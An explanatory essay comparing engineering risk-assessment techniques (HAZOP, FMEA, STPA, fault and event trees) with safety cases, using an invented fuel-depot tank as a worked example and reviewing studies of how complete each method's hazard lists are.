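# What risk-assessment techniques are for, and whether they can replace safety cases

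## What risk assessment and safety cases are each meant to do

Risk assessment means working out what harm a system could cause, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Engineers have developed dozens of techniques for it and use them on chemical plants, aircraft, railways and medical devices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British regulators require one from the operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, and some AI companies have taken up the idea for their most capable models.

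Risk assessment and safety cases overlap a good deal. Nobody can argue that a refinery is safe without discussing its risks, and an engineer who has assessed those risks properly has most of what they need to judge whether it is safe. One might reasonably ask what the argument in a safety case adds, and whether an organisation with good risk assessments could do without it.

In an online discussion, an engineer with a decade in oil and gas asked AI safety researchers why they had settled on safety cases, which the engineer had never come across at work. The engineer pointed out that the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Risk management* (2019), the international standard known as IEC 31010, describes many other ways to assess risk. The engineer suggested that safety cases might have caught on because they consist purely of text, are easy to follow and require no grounding in concepts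 such as hazard and consequence.

One reply said that almost nothing on that list of techniques is an alternative approach to the problem safety cases try to solve. Brainstorming, for example, is on the list, but nobody would propose it as a substitute for a safety case. Another researcher called the safety case a "meta-framework", meaning that it can use the results of other techniques as evidence. On this view, safety cases are attractive for AI because they are flexible about the kind of evidence they admit and because they aim at a claim about the overall risk from a system, which most of the techniques supposedly cannot provide.

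The engineer was right to accept the point about flexibility and reject the one about overall risk. Safety engineers routinely put a figure on overall risk, for instance to show that a plant meets a fatality threshold of 1 in 10,000 and that reducing the risk further would be impractical. The remark about never having come across a safety case is less persuasive, since HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, administers regulations that require them for offshore oil and gas installations. The main question is still what is left for a safety case to do if the techniques can produce a figure for the whole system.

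### Hazard, risk and safety

Engineers use some words more narrowly than other people do, which causes much of the confusion in such exchanges. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so a tank full of petrol is a hazard even if it never leaks.

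Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The likelihood depends on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether the people nearby can get away. For the tank, exposure means being within reach of a fire, and a hazardous event could be petrol escaping and catching fire. Two identical tanks can therefore carry very different risks if one stands in an empty field and the other beside an office.

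ISO 31000, the general risk management standard that IEC 31010 accompanies, divides risk assessment into three stages. The assessors first identify risks, such as a tank overflowing. They then analyse each risk by working out what could cause it, how often to expect it and what would follow. Finally, they evaluate the risk by comparing the result with a criterion for how much risk is too much. Deciding what to do about a risk comes after the assessment. Once the operator has changed the tank or how people use it, the assessors repeat the assessment to see whether the remaining risk is low enough.

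The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Safety, by this definition, depends on a value judgement. An analyst can estimate that a tank will catch fire once in 5,000 years, but somebody must decide what frequency is tolerable before the tank can be called safe or unsafe. The public tends to hear "safe" as "protected from all hazards", so ISO/IEC discourage using the word as a label and prefer, for example, "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

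### The techniques on the IEC list

The engineer remembered about thirty techniques in the standard, which is close to the number in the first edition, from 2009. The second edition replaced it in June 2019, and its contents pages list 42 techniques in ten groups. IEC intends to leave the second edition unchanged until 2027.

| What the group is for | Techniques | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting views from stakeholders and experts | 5 | Delphi technique: experts give their judgements separately, over several rounds, with feedback in between |
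| Identifying risk | 5 | HAZOP (hazard and operability study): a team looks for hazards by imagining deviations from the intended design |
| Determining sources, causes and drivers of risk | 2 | Ishikawa or "fishbone" diagram: a drawing that sorts the possible causes of one effect into branches |
| Analysing controls, meaning safeguards | 3 | Bow-tie: a diagram with causes on the left of an unwanted event, consequences on the right and safeguards along each path |
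| Understanding consequences and likelihood | 10 | Fault tree: a logic diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that cause it |
| Analysing dependencies and interactions | 2 | Causal mapping: a network of causes and effects |
| Providing a measure of risk | 3 | Value at risk: the loss that an investor should exceed only with a stated small probability |
| Evaluating the significance of risk | 5 | ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable): the test that further risk reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth |
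| Selecting between options | 4 | Cost/benefit analysis: a comparison of what each option costs with what it gains |
| Recording and reporting | 3 | Risk register: a running list of known risks and what people are doing about them |

The same groups contain several other techniques that matter for industrial safety. FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), in which analysts ask how each component can fail and what follows, is grouped with HAZOP. LOPA (layers of protection analysis), a simplified calculation of whether independent safeguards reduce a risk enough, is grouped with the bow-tie. Event trees, which work forwards from an event through the branches that decide its outcome, are grouped with fault trees. Some entries have little to do with accidents, because the standard defines risk more broadly than the safety guide does, to cover any effect of uncertainty on any objective, including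 welcome effects. Its list therefore includes an investor's measure of loss as well as toxicology.

The safety case is not among the 42 techniques in the IEC standard, but this doesn't settle whether it is a risk-assessment technique. IEC describe the standard as an introduction to selected techniques, and it omits some obvious candidates. One is STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a technique for finding hazards by looking for control actions that would be unsafe in some context even if no component fails.

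The way the list groups techniques is better evidence. Each group serves one job within an assessment or the decision that follows it, and no group is for arguing that the results together justify running the plant. Even after an engineer has used one technique from every group, someone still has to explain why the findings are enough.

Even so, the reply overstated the gap. The same standard has clauses on checking results, analysing their uncertainty and reporting how the assessors reached them. According to the standard, the techniques can be used to "demonstrate that regulatory and other requirements have been satisfied". A company that did everything in the standard thoroughly and documented the work would already have much of what goes into a safety case. It remains an open question whether the missing part is important enough to need its own document.

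The standard also describes its techniques as most useful where complexity is moderate and some information exists. In familiar situations, people can usually follow established rules and earlier assessments. In very novel or complex situations, where there is little experience to draw on, conventional analysis "might not be useful or meaningful", and the best assessors can do may be to combine several techniques for a partial understanding and then use their judgement. Writing a safety case does not remove this limit, because a safety case also needs evidence, which often comes from the same techniques. The engineer in the online discussion came to a similar view, granting that the safety case might be a meta-framework but adding that its quality would then depend on how well people had chosen and carried out the underlying techniques.

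### What a safety case has to show

The British Ministry of Defence's safety standard defines a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Together, the argument and evidence must be convincing, understandable and sound. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for equipment projects, places risk assessment at the core of a safety case, which brings together the results of all the safety assessment and risk management work on a project. The evidence can include test results, calculations, records of past use and expert judgement.

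The ministry asks for more than those results. The safety case should also contain evidence that the assessment suited the equipment and the level of risk, that the safety requirements were the right ones, that the people in key roles were competent and that the organisation ran its safety management as planned. A fault tree cannot provide this evidence, and even one drawn without error may describe a system that the builders have since changed.

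The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, takes a similar view. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for inspectors, says that a nuclear safety case should include a systematic analysis of faults, with their likelihoods and consequences, and should demonstrate that the risks are within legal limits and as low as reasonably practicable. These elements amount to a risk assessment. But the safety case should also set out the operating limits and maintenance needed for its argument to remain true, and identify weaknesses in the argument, including any optimism or uncertainty.

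The guide identifies the owner and main user of a safety case as the duty holder, the company or person legally responsible for the system's safety. The safety case should allow for independent review, including by the regulator, but it should meet the duty holder's needs first. Practice seems to have drifted from this. Before ONR published the guide in June 2026, a taskforce commissioned by the prime minister had called for a fundamental reset of how the nuclear industry develops safety cases. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the guide as a way to help return safety cases to their original purpose, as practical documents that people use to run a plant safely. It contrasts these with documents that companies produce mainly to satisfy the regulator, which suggests that a fair number of safety cases had come to serve mainly that purpose.

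ONR already accepts an ordinary risk assessment in place of a separate safety case for some familiar, low-stakes work with radiation. Hospitals and factories manage such work through the risk assessments that general radiation and workplace law requires. When a nuclear site does the same sort of work, and the work has no significant effect on nuclear safety, meeting those general requirements is usually enough to satisfy the licence condition that calls for a safety case. The dispute is about reactors, refineries and other systems where a mistake could kill many people.

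### Comparing the methods on one example

It is fairer to compare risk-assessment techniques and safety cases by what question each is meant to answer, for whom, and with what assumptions. Asking whether a HAZOP is better than a safety case makes little sense, much like asking whether a blood test is better than a diagnosis. The assumptions are the easiest part to forget, because what one method assumes is often what another is meant to check. A set of techniques might be enough if they can check all of one another's assumptions, but any assumptions they always miss have to be checked some other way.

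We will use an invented petrol tank at a fuel depot as the test case. Operators fill it 100 times a year. A level control should stop each fill at the right height, but it fails once in 1,000 fills, or about once every ten years. The petrol then keeps rising until one of two safeguards stops it. The first is an alarm in the control room, which should prompt an operator to close the inlet valve. This response fails 1 time in 10. The second is an automatic trip, which closes the valve if the petrol rises further. It fails 1 time in 100. If both safeguards fail, petrol spills over the top of the tank, and its vapour can catch fire.

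Although the depot is simple and the figures are round, the description takes a lot for granted. It mentions only one thing that can go wrong during a fill, and a HAZOP team would look for the others. An analyst building a fault tree would take overflow as the event to study and use the failure figures to calculate how often to expect it. A safety case author would have to defend the figures themselves, explaining where the 1 in 10 came from, whether it holds at four in the morning with one operator on shift, and whether a single broken sensor could disable both the alarm and the trip.

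## Finding hazards with HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

An analyst can calculate how often the petrol tank will overflow only after somebody has identified overflow as a hazard. People who list hazards from memory mostly list the ones they have met before, so engineers use methods that have them ask the same questions at every point in a design.

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA are among the best known of these methods. A HAZOP team looks for departures from the design, FMEA analysts for parts that could fail and STPA analysts for unsafe commands. Engineers call this hazard identification, but most of the work is finding the ways a known hazard, such as petrol at a depot, could hurt somebody.

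### HAZOP

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries, then a major British chemical company, in the early 1960s. Three people met three days a week for four months to review the design of a new phenol plant. They first asked what alternatives there were to the design, and later asked how the plant might deviate from what its designers intended, which is the question HAZOP teams still ask.

The team needs a settled design, usually a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. The team should have at least five members, including a designer, someone who will operate the plant, a recorder and a leader from outside the design team. They divide the diagram into sections called nodes and agree what each node is supposed to do. One node might be the tank and its inlet pipe, which should take in petrol up to a set height and hold it there.

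The team then combines parameters, such as flow, level and temperature, with a short list of guide words. Every combination that makes sense is a deviation to discuss.

| Guide word | A deviation at the tank |
|---|---|
| No | No flow: the supply pump stops in the middle of a delivery |
| More | More level: petrol rises above the set height |
| Less | Less pressure: a pump draws petrol out while the vent is blocked, and the vacuum buckles the tank |
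| As well as | Water comes in with the petrol |
| Part of | A blended fuel arrives without one of its ingredients |
| Reverse | Reverse flow: petrol runs back down the supply pipe |
| Other than | Somebody sends a different fuel to the tank |

Some of these deviations would only be a nuisance, which is why the method's name includes operability. For each one, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences, notes the existing safeguards and decides whether they are enough. The row for "more level" might look like this:

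| Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level control fails to stop a fill | Petrol spills over the top; its vapour may catch fire and kill people nearby | Alarm and operator response; automatic trip | Find out whether the alarm and the trip depend on the same sensor |

A medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, needs around 40 such meetings. Much of the discussion is repetitive because the same accident can come up under several guide words. An overflow, for example, could appear under "more level", "more flow" into the tank or "less flow" out of it. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, say this repetition gives the team a second chance to spot what it missed, but the tedium can also make people less keen to suggest anything.

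### FMEA

FMEA grew out of American military work on reliability in the 1940s. It later spread through the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. FMEA analysts start from a list of parts, rather than from the process as a HAZOP team does. If they are studying a procedure, such as giving out medicines on a ward, they start from its steps.

In FMEA, analysts write down what each part is for and every way it could fail to do that, known as its failure modes. They then trace the effects of each failure mode, first on the surrounding equipment and then on the whole system. On a tank, for example, the level gauge could go blank, read too high, read too low or stick. Some of these failures are much more dangerous than others. An operator will probably notice a blank display, but a stuck gauge looks the same as a working gauge on a tank that nobody is filling.

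Many teams also score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first. With invented scores, the row for a stuck gauge might be:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
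| Level gauge | Sticks at one height | Level control does not stop the fill, and petrol overflows unless another safeguard works | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) draws on earlier work by Bowles to explain why multiplying the scores is a mistake. The scores are ranks, so they put failures in order but don't measure how far apart they are. In the hospital FMEAs that Shebl and colleagues examined, an occurrence score of 8 meant about once a month and a score of 9 meant once every three or four days. That is roughly eight times as often, but moving from 8 to 9 raises the risk priority number by only an eighth.

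The choice of numbers can even decide which failure the team deals with first. Suppose one failure scores 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and another scores 5, 5 and 4. Multiplying the scores gives 81 and 100, so the team will deal with the second failure first. But the severity scores only show the order of the levels, so the team could just as well have given its ten levels doubling numbers (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The products would then be 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 and 16 × 5 × 4 = 320, which reverses the ranking even though the team's judgement of each failure is the same.

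Bowles also found that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible products, and that some of them, such as 60 and 72, can each come from 24 different sets of scores. A failure with a severity score of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does one with a severity score of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising each severity score by one point increases the first product by 64 and the second by 24.

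Multiplying likelihood by severity still makes sense when both are real quantities. If a kind of fire happens once in 100 years and kills two people on average, the product of 0.02 deaths a year is meaningful. A team without such figures would do better to look at every failure with a very high severity score, whatever the product of its scores. The ranking is optional, and an FMEA without it is still a useful list of how the parts can fail.

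### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has been developing STPA since 2004, and she and John Thomas wrote its handbook. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) complains that users of older methods look mainly for things that break or stray from normal conditions. Many modern accidents happen while the parts are doing what their designers intended. Software rarely breaks the way a valve does, and more often does exactly what somebody specified, in a situation they had not foreseen.

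One of Leveson's examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst because tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, and they gave off gas. The liquid in a connected vessel had also risen too high, so the automatic protective equipment worked as designed and closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor blew up.

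STPA has four steps. In the first, analysts decide which losses to prevent, such as deaths, and which system states could lead to them. They call these states hazards, a narrower use of the word than usual. At the depot, the hazard would be a tank with too much petrol in it, rather than the petrol itself.

Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands. Commands run down the diagram, and information about the results comes back up. It can include managers and regulators as well as operators and software. Each controller acts on a model of the system's current state, and that model may be wrong.

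In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. They consider four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here for an operator's command to fill the tank:

| Kind of unsafe control action | At the tank |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The depot runs short of petrol, but nobody is in danger |
| Giving the command | The operator starts a fill when the tank has no room for the delivery |
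| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator starts a fill before a maintenance crew has closed the tank's drain |
| Stopping too soon or going on too long | The fill continues after the petrol has reached the set height |

Finally, they look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe action. Suppose a tank's gauge sends a reading every 15 minutes, which was often enough until the supplier installed a faster pump. A competent operator sees a reading from before a colleague's last top-up, concludes that there is plenty of room and starts filling a tank that has none. The level control uses the same out-of-date reading, so it stops the fill too late, even though nothing has broken and the operator has followed the procedure.

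The analysts can turn this scenario into a requirement, for instance that the system must refuse to start a fill if the level reading is more than a minute old. Because the requirement traces back to a hazard and a loss, an engineer who later wants to remove it can see what it was for. The drawback is the volume of material. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of entries can grow exponentially, and attempts to automate part of the work.

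### What each method tends to miss

A good team might find the out-of-date reading with any of the methods, but a HAZOP would help it less. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, point out that a HAZOP team looks for departures from the design and so assumes that the design itself is safe. A reading every 15 minutes is part of the design, so the team may not question it. The team might still find the problem by adding guide words such as "late".

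FMEA analysts would have even less reason to notice the problem, since no part has failed. They also consider one failure at a time. If a gauge sticks while a technician has the automatic trip switched off, the combination is much more dangerous than either event alone, but the FMEA table has no row for it. But FMEA is the most likely of the three methods to distinguish a stuck gauge from a dead one, whereas a HAZOP team may well write only "level control fails".

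A HAZOP is better suited to the physical behaviour of the petrol. If an operator closes the valves at both ends of a full pipe on a hot day, the trapped petrol will expand and may burst the pipe. A HAZOP team would be led to this hazard by considering "more temperature". FMEA analysts could miss it because every valve is working, and STPA analysts would find it only if they asked when closing a valve is unsafe.

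All of these searches also depend on the information the analysts have. A piping diagram, for example, does not show an office beside the tank. Rushton and colleagues note that engineers often have not settled the layout of a new plant by the time of the HAZOP, which makes it harder to judge how an accident would spread.

### Whether separate teams find the same hazards

If a method is thorough, two competent teams that use it on the same system should produce similar lists. In 2009, researchers tested this with FMEA at two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. A team at each hospital analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists. The teams also scored failures so differently that they would have prioritised different problems.

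Together the teams had found 83 different failures, so each had found about 60% of the combined list. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. The same calculation here gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 failures, of which about 64 were on neither list. This estimate could be well off, because obvious failures tend to appear on both lists, which makes it too low, while real differences between the hospitals would make it too high.

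Shebl and colleagues also compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the trust. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common type of incident in the reports, and neither team had thought of them. The teams also expected most failures to happen far more often than they appeared in the reports. Under-reporting may explain that difference, since hospital staff do not report every mistake, but it cannot explain why both teams overlooked missed doses.

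HAZOP teams have done no better in a similar test. In *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator*, Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues (2026) gave eight teams the same diagram of a separator, a vessel that splits the output of an oil or gas well into gas, light oil and water. Using an industry checklist, three process safety experts agreed on a list of 54 accident scenarios for it. The teams found between 13 and 19 of these (24% to 35%), with an average of 29%. Mukharror and colleagues also cite a 1982 study by Taylor, in which a HAZOP of a distillation unit found 22% of the scenarios.

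These percentages probably understate how well the teams did. A team got credit for a scenario only if its worksheet stated both the cause and the consequence, and many scenarios on the experts' list are similar. For example, one valve that fails shut accounts for several of the 54 scenarios because it can cause damage in several places, and a team that discussed the valve once might have prevented all of those.

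The teams also missed some of the same scenarios, which is harder to explain away. The experts' scenarios fell under 18 kinds of deviation, such as a blocked outlet that leads to high pressure. All eight teams covered the blocked outlet. None covered corrosion, erosion or the expansion of trapped liquid, and none covered any scenario about temperature, although "more temperature" is a standard HAZOP deviation. Hiring a second team would not have helped much with these, and agreement among teams may only mean that they have the same habits.

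A leader's experience seems to help a team find more scenarios. The leaders had 4 to 19 years of experience, and differences in experience accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the number of scenarios found. With only eight teams, that figure could easily be due to chance, but it fits Rushton and colleagues' view that a HAZOP's completeness depends critically on the skill of the leader and the team.

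The way companies carried out a HAZOP also varied. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators for HSE soon after Britain introduced offshore safety cases in 1992, and found that nearly all had altered the industry's standard guidelines in their own way. Some recorded every guide word, including those that had revealed no hazard, while others recorded only the items that called for action. A regulator who reads the shorter kind of record cannot tell whether the team considered reverse flow and found it harmless or never discussed it. Some procedures paid too little attention to start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which tend to be more dangerous than normal running.

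### Hazards that came to light in accidents

Accidents are another check on completeness, because investigators can check whether the earlier analysis mentioned what happened. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, did this with cases from the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents. Kaszniak concluded that companies kept misapplying the techniques and so missed hazards or failed to appreciate them. By then, the industry had more than 30 years of voluntary experience with the techniques, and US regulations had required such analyses for certain highly hazardous processes for well over a decade.

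Some failures of this kind happen after the team has found the hazard. In 2025 AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, published a list of ten common misses. One is overlooking where a relief valve discharges, which is a gap in the search, but another is failing to follow up action items for hazards the team did find. A dissertation by Alshethry, cited by Mukharror and colleagues, linked incomplete scenarios to 52.5% of incidents, but this figure counts cases in which nobody had carried out a hazard analysis.

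Accidents are also a biased sample. If a HAZOP team finds a hazard and the company removes it, there is no accident to report. So these cases show that thorough-looking analyses can miss fatal problems, but not how often this happens.

The most detailed case comes from a fertiliser plant, in a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues that Leveson recounts. Before the plant started up, an experienced team did a HAZOP of the system that removes carbon dioxide, and independent reviewers checked the results. The team produced 436 actions but did not notice that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close whenever another unit, the methanator, shut itself down. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

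A separate team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before start-up and without knowing about the fire. This team found the missing valve closure, although it was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

This is an impressive result, and the precautions against hindsight were good. But the researchers chose a plant where the HAZOP was already known to have missed the cause of an accident, so on the main test STPA could only match or beat it. A fair trial would also include plants where an STPA was done first and missed something. Leveson invented STPA, and John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with her, seems to have co-written the study. Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

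### STPA compared with the older methods

Supporters of STPA often claim that it covers all the causes that older methods identify, and more. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes this view as common. If the claim were true, a company could drop the older methods.

The evidence from people with no stake in STPA does not support this. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. The FMEA produced 21 hazards and the STPA 22. Going by their row-by-row comparison, 30 hazards were distinct, with 11 found by both methods, 11 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors between components. Neither method found any hazards from human error, perhaps because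 the driver has little to do in such a system.

Sulaman had also led the STPA analysis, which the researchers had published earlier, so the two searches were not fully independent. If anything, this should have made the lists more alike. The eight hazards that came only from FMEA are therefore a problem for the idea that STPA makes FMEA redundant.

Heikkilä and colleagues, at the Finnish research centre VTT, compared STPA with HAZOP on driverless vehicles that move containers around a port. Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP, and both analyses took about the same time. The teams identified mostly similar scenarios, because many of the dangers came from commands that arrived late or in the wrong order, and both methods have prompts for timing. This is weaker evidence than the car study because the teams were very small, they exchanged some ideas while agreeing on a description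 of the system beforehand, and they judged the methods from experience rather than by counting scenarios.

The results of a controlled experiment were more clearly in favour of STPA. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups. The groups analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system, using a different technique each time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then pooled the software safety requirements the groups had produced and calculated each technique's share.

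| Technique | Share of all requirements | Share of the types of requirement | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 |

The comparison between STPA and FMEA is more interesting than the one with fault trees, which were bound to do poorly because an analyst has to know the unwanted event before drawing one. The students found about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but they also took longer, so they found only about 10% more per minute. They had little experience of safety analysis, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner belong to a research group that develops software for STPA. Even with the best technique, the students found fewer than half of the requirements that they found using all three.

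Companies have also reported good results with STPA without comparing it to anything. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which recommends the method to AI developers, two Google engineers applied it part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents. Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented them, but engineers who already know about an incident can easily overestimate how obvious its cause was. John Thomas also co-wrote this account.

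STPA seems to find software and control problems that the older methods handle badly, so a company with a heavily automated plant has good reason to use it. It is much less clear that STPA should replace HAZOP or FMEA. None of these comparisons had two teams apply STPA to the same system, so they don't show whether STPA teams would agree with each other. The older methods look unreliable partly because researchers have tested them this way.

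### What a list of hazards leaves open

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness. They argue that only a system approach covering people as well as equipment can provide it, but the comparisons above give little reason to think that any method can. A team can ask every question on its worksheet and still miss a hazard because nobody thought of it.

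Engineers can still learn something about what their analysis has missed. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, asks that analysts at least know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. A team can check its list against past accidents at similar plants, or give the design to a second team that uses a different method. In the car study, two methods together produced 30 hazards, while either alone produced about 20. Each check makes it less likely that a serious hazard is missing, but somebody then has to judge whether the checks were enough for a plant that could kill people. That judgement needs reasons that the list of hazards does not contain, such as the team's experience and how it dealt with start-up and maintenance.

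Even a complete list would not show that the tank is safe enough. The HAZOP row lists an overflow that could kill people, and an alarm and a trip to prevent it. The FMEA row gives a score of 216, which is not a frequency, and the STPA entry describes a believable sequence of events but not its likelihood. A reader of all three would know a good deal about how petrol could spill, but not whether to expect a spill once in ten years or once in a million.

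## Calculating accident frequency with fault trees and event trees

To estimate how often the petrol tank will overflow, an analyst can draw a fault tree, working backwards from the overflow, called the top event, to the failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from the overflow to its possible consequences, such as a fatal fire.

### How a fault tree works

Engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, developed fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman nuclear missile. According to Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written for a later version of the missile, a Bell report of September 1962 introduced the idea. The US Air Force wanted to know how likely a missile was to launch by accident. Nobody could answer this from experience, but engineers had failure rates for the missile's electronic parts, and a fault tree let them combine those rates.

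The analyst writes down the top event, asks what could directly cause it, and joins the answers to it with a gate. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, and stops on reaching failures simple enough to have known probabilities. For the tank, the tree looks like this:

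- Petrol overflows (AND)
  - Level control fails to stop a fill: 0.1 times a year
  - Alarm response fails (OR)
    - Alarm is dead: 0.02
    - Operator is too slow: 0.08
  - Automatic trip fails: 0.01

Under the OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities, which gives 0.1. This is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where the alarm is dead and the operator would also have been too slow. If the two failures are independent, the exact answer is 0.02 + 0.08 − (0.02 × 0.08), or 0.0984. Engineers usually ignore the difference, a shortcut called the rare-event approximation. It errs on the side of caution and works well for small probabilities, but not for large ones. For two independent events with a probability of 0.5 each, adding gives a probability of 1 that at least one happens, when the true figure is 0.75.

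The analyst multiplies the figures under the AND gate. If the safeguards are independent, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Only the figure for the level control is a frequency of failure. The other two are probabilities that a safeguard won't work when needed.

Those probabilities depend on maintenance as well as on the equipment. Suppose the alarm breaks about once in 25 years and a technician tests it once a year. A broken alarm then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the alarm is out of order for 0.5 ÷ 25, or 2%, of the time. Monthly tests would bring this below 0.2%. In the Minuteman analysis, Boeing similarly counted a failure as lasting 48 hours if normal maintenance would find and repair it, but at least the whole interval between tests if only a periodic test would reveal it.

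### Cut sets and common-cause failure

A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, here an overflow. Analysts look for minimal cut sets, which would no longer cause the overflow if any one failure were removed. The tank has two minimal cut sets so far. Both include failure of the level control and the trip, and the third failure is a dead alarm in one set and a slow operator in the other.

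All of this assumes that the trip is no more likely to fail when the alarm has failed, which may well be false. Even if each safeguard has its own sensor, a technician might calibrate both sensors with the same faulty instrument, so that both read too low and neither safeguard reacts in time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason.

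Suppose there is a 0.005 chance that a calibration error has disabled both the alarm and the trip. The error now belongs in the tree twice, once as a cause of the alarm response failing and once as a cause of the trip failing. The safeguards both fail if there is a dead alarm, a slow operator or a calibration error, and also a trip failure or a calibration error. Multiplying this out gives six combinations. But a calibration error is enough by itself, so the analyst can drop the three combinations that pair it with something else. This leaves three minimal cut sets, each of which also includes the failure of the level control:

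| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Overflows a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level control fails; calibration error disables alarm and trip | 0.1 × 0.005 | 0.0005 | 83% |
| Level control fails; operator is too slow; trip fails | 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.01 | 0.00008 | 13% |
| Level control fails; alarm is dead; trip fails | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 | 0.00002 | 3% |
| All three | | 0.0006 | |

The tank now overflows about once in 1,700 years, six times as often as before. The shares also help the depot decide what to fix. Buying a trip ten times as reliable would cut the frequency only from 0.0006 to 0.00051 a year. Halving the chance of a calibration error, perhaps by having different technicians calibrate the two sensors with different instruments, would cut the frequency to 0.00035 and probably cost less.

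The 0.005 is also the hardest figure to find evidence for. Analysts without records of such errors often assume that a fixed fraction of a component's failures would disable its partner too. If they assumed this for 10% of the trip's failures, the chance of a shared failure would be 0.001 and the tank would overflow 0.0002 times a year, a third of the figure in the table.

In real disputes the gap can be far larger. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts an argument among American nuclear experts in the late 1960s about how often a reactor would fail to shut itself down when something went wrong. General Electric put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated American reactors, thought a shutdown system would fail about 1 time in 1,000, and one of the AEC's advisers accused General Electric of using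 "fake probabilities". The AEC's side took account of common causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, and a defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

Multiplying failure probabilities can easily produce a very small number. If five safeguards each fail 1 time in 1,000 and are independent, they will all fail together 1 time in 1,000 trillion. A very small result is therefore a good reason to check the independence assumption first.

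### From an overflow to a fatal fire

Most overflows would not kill anyone. An analyst uses an event tree to work out how many would, by starting from the overflow and adding a branch for each thing that affects the outcome. Suppose the vapour ignites 0.3 of the time and there are people nearby 0.5 of the time. The tree then has three outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of overflows | Times a year, independent safeguards | Times a year, with calibration error |
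|---|---|---|---|
| No ignition | 0.7 | 0.00007 | 0.00042 |
| Fire with nobody nearby | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.000015 | 0.00009 |
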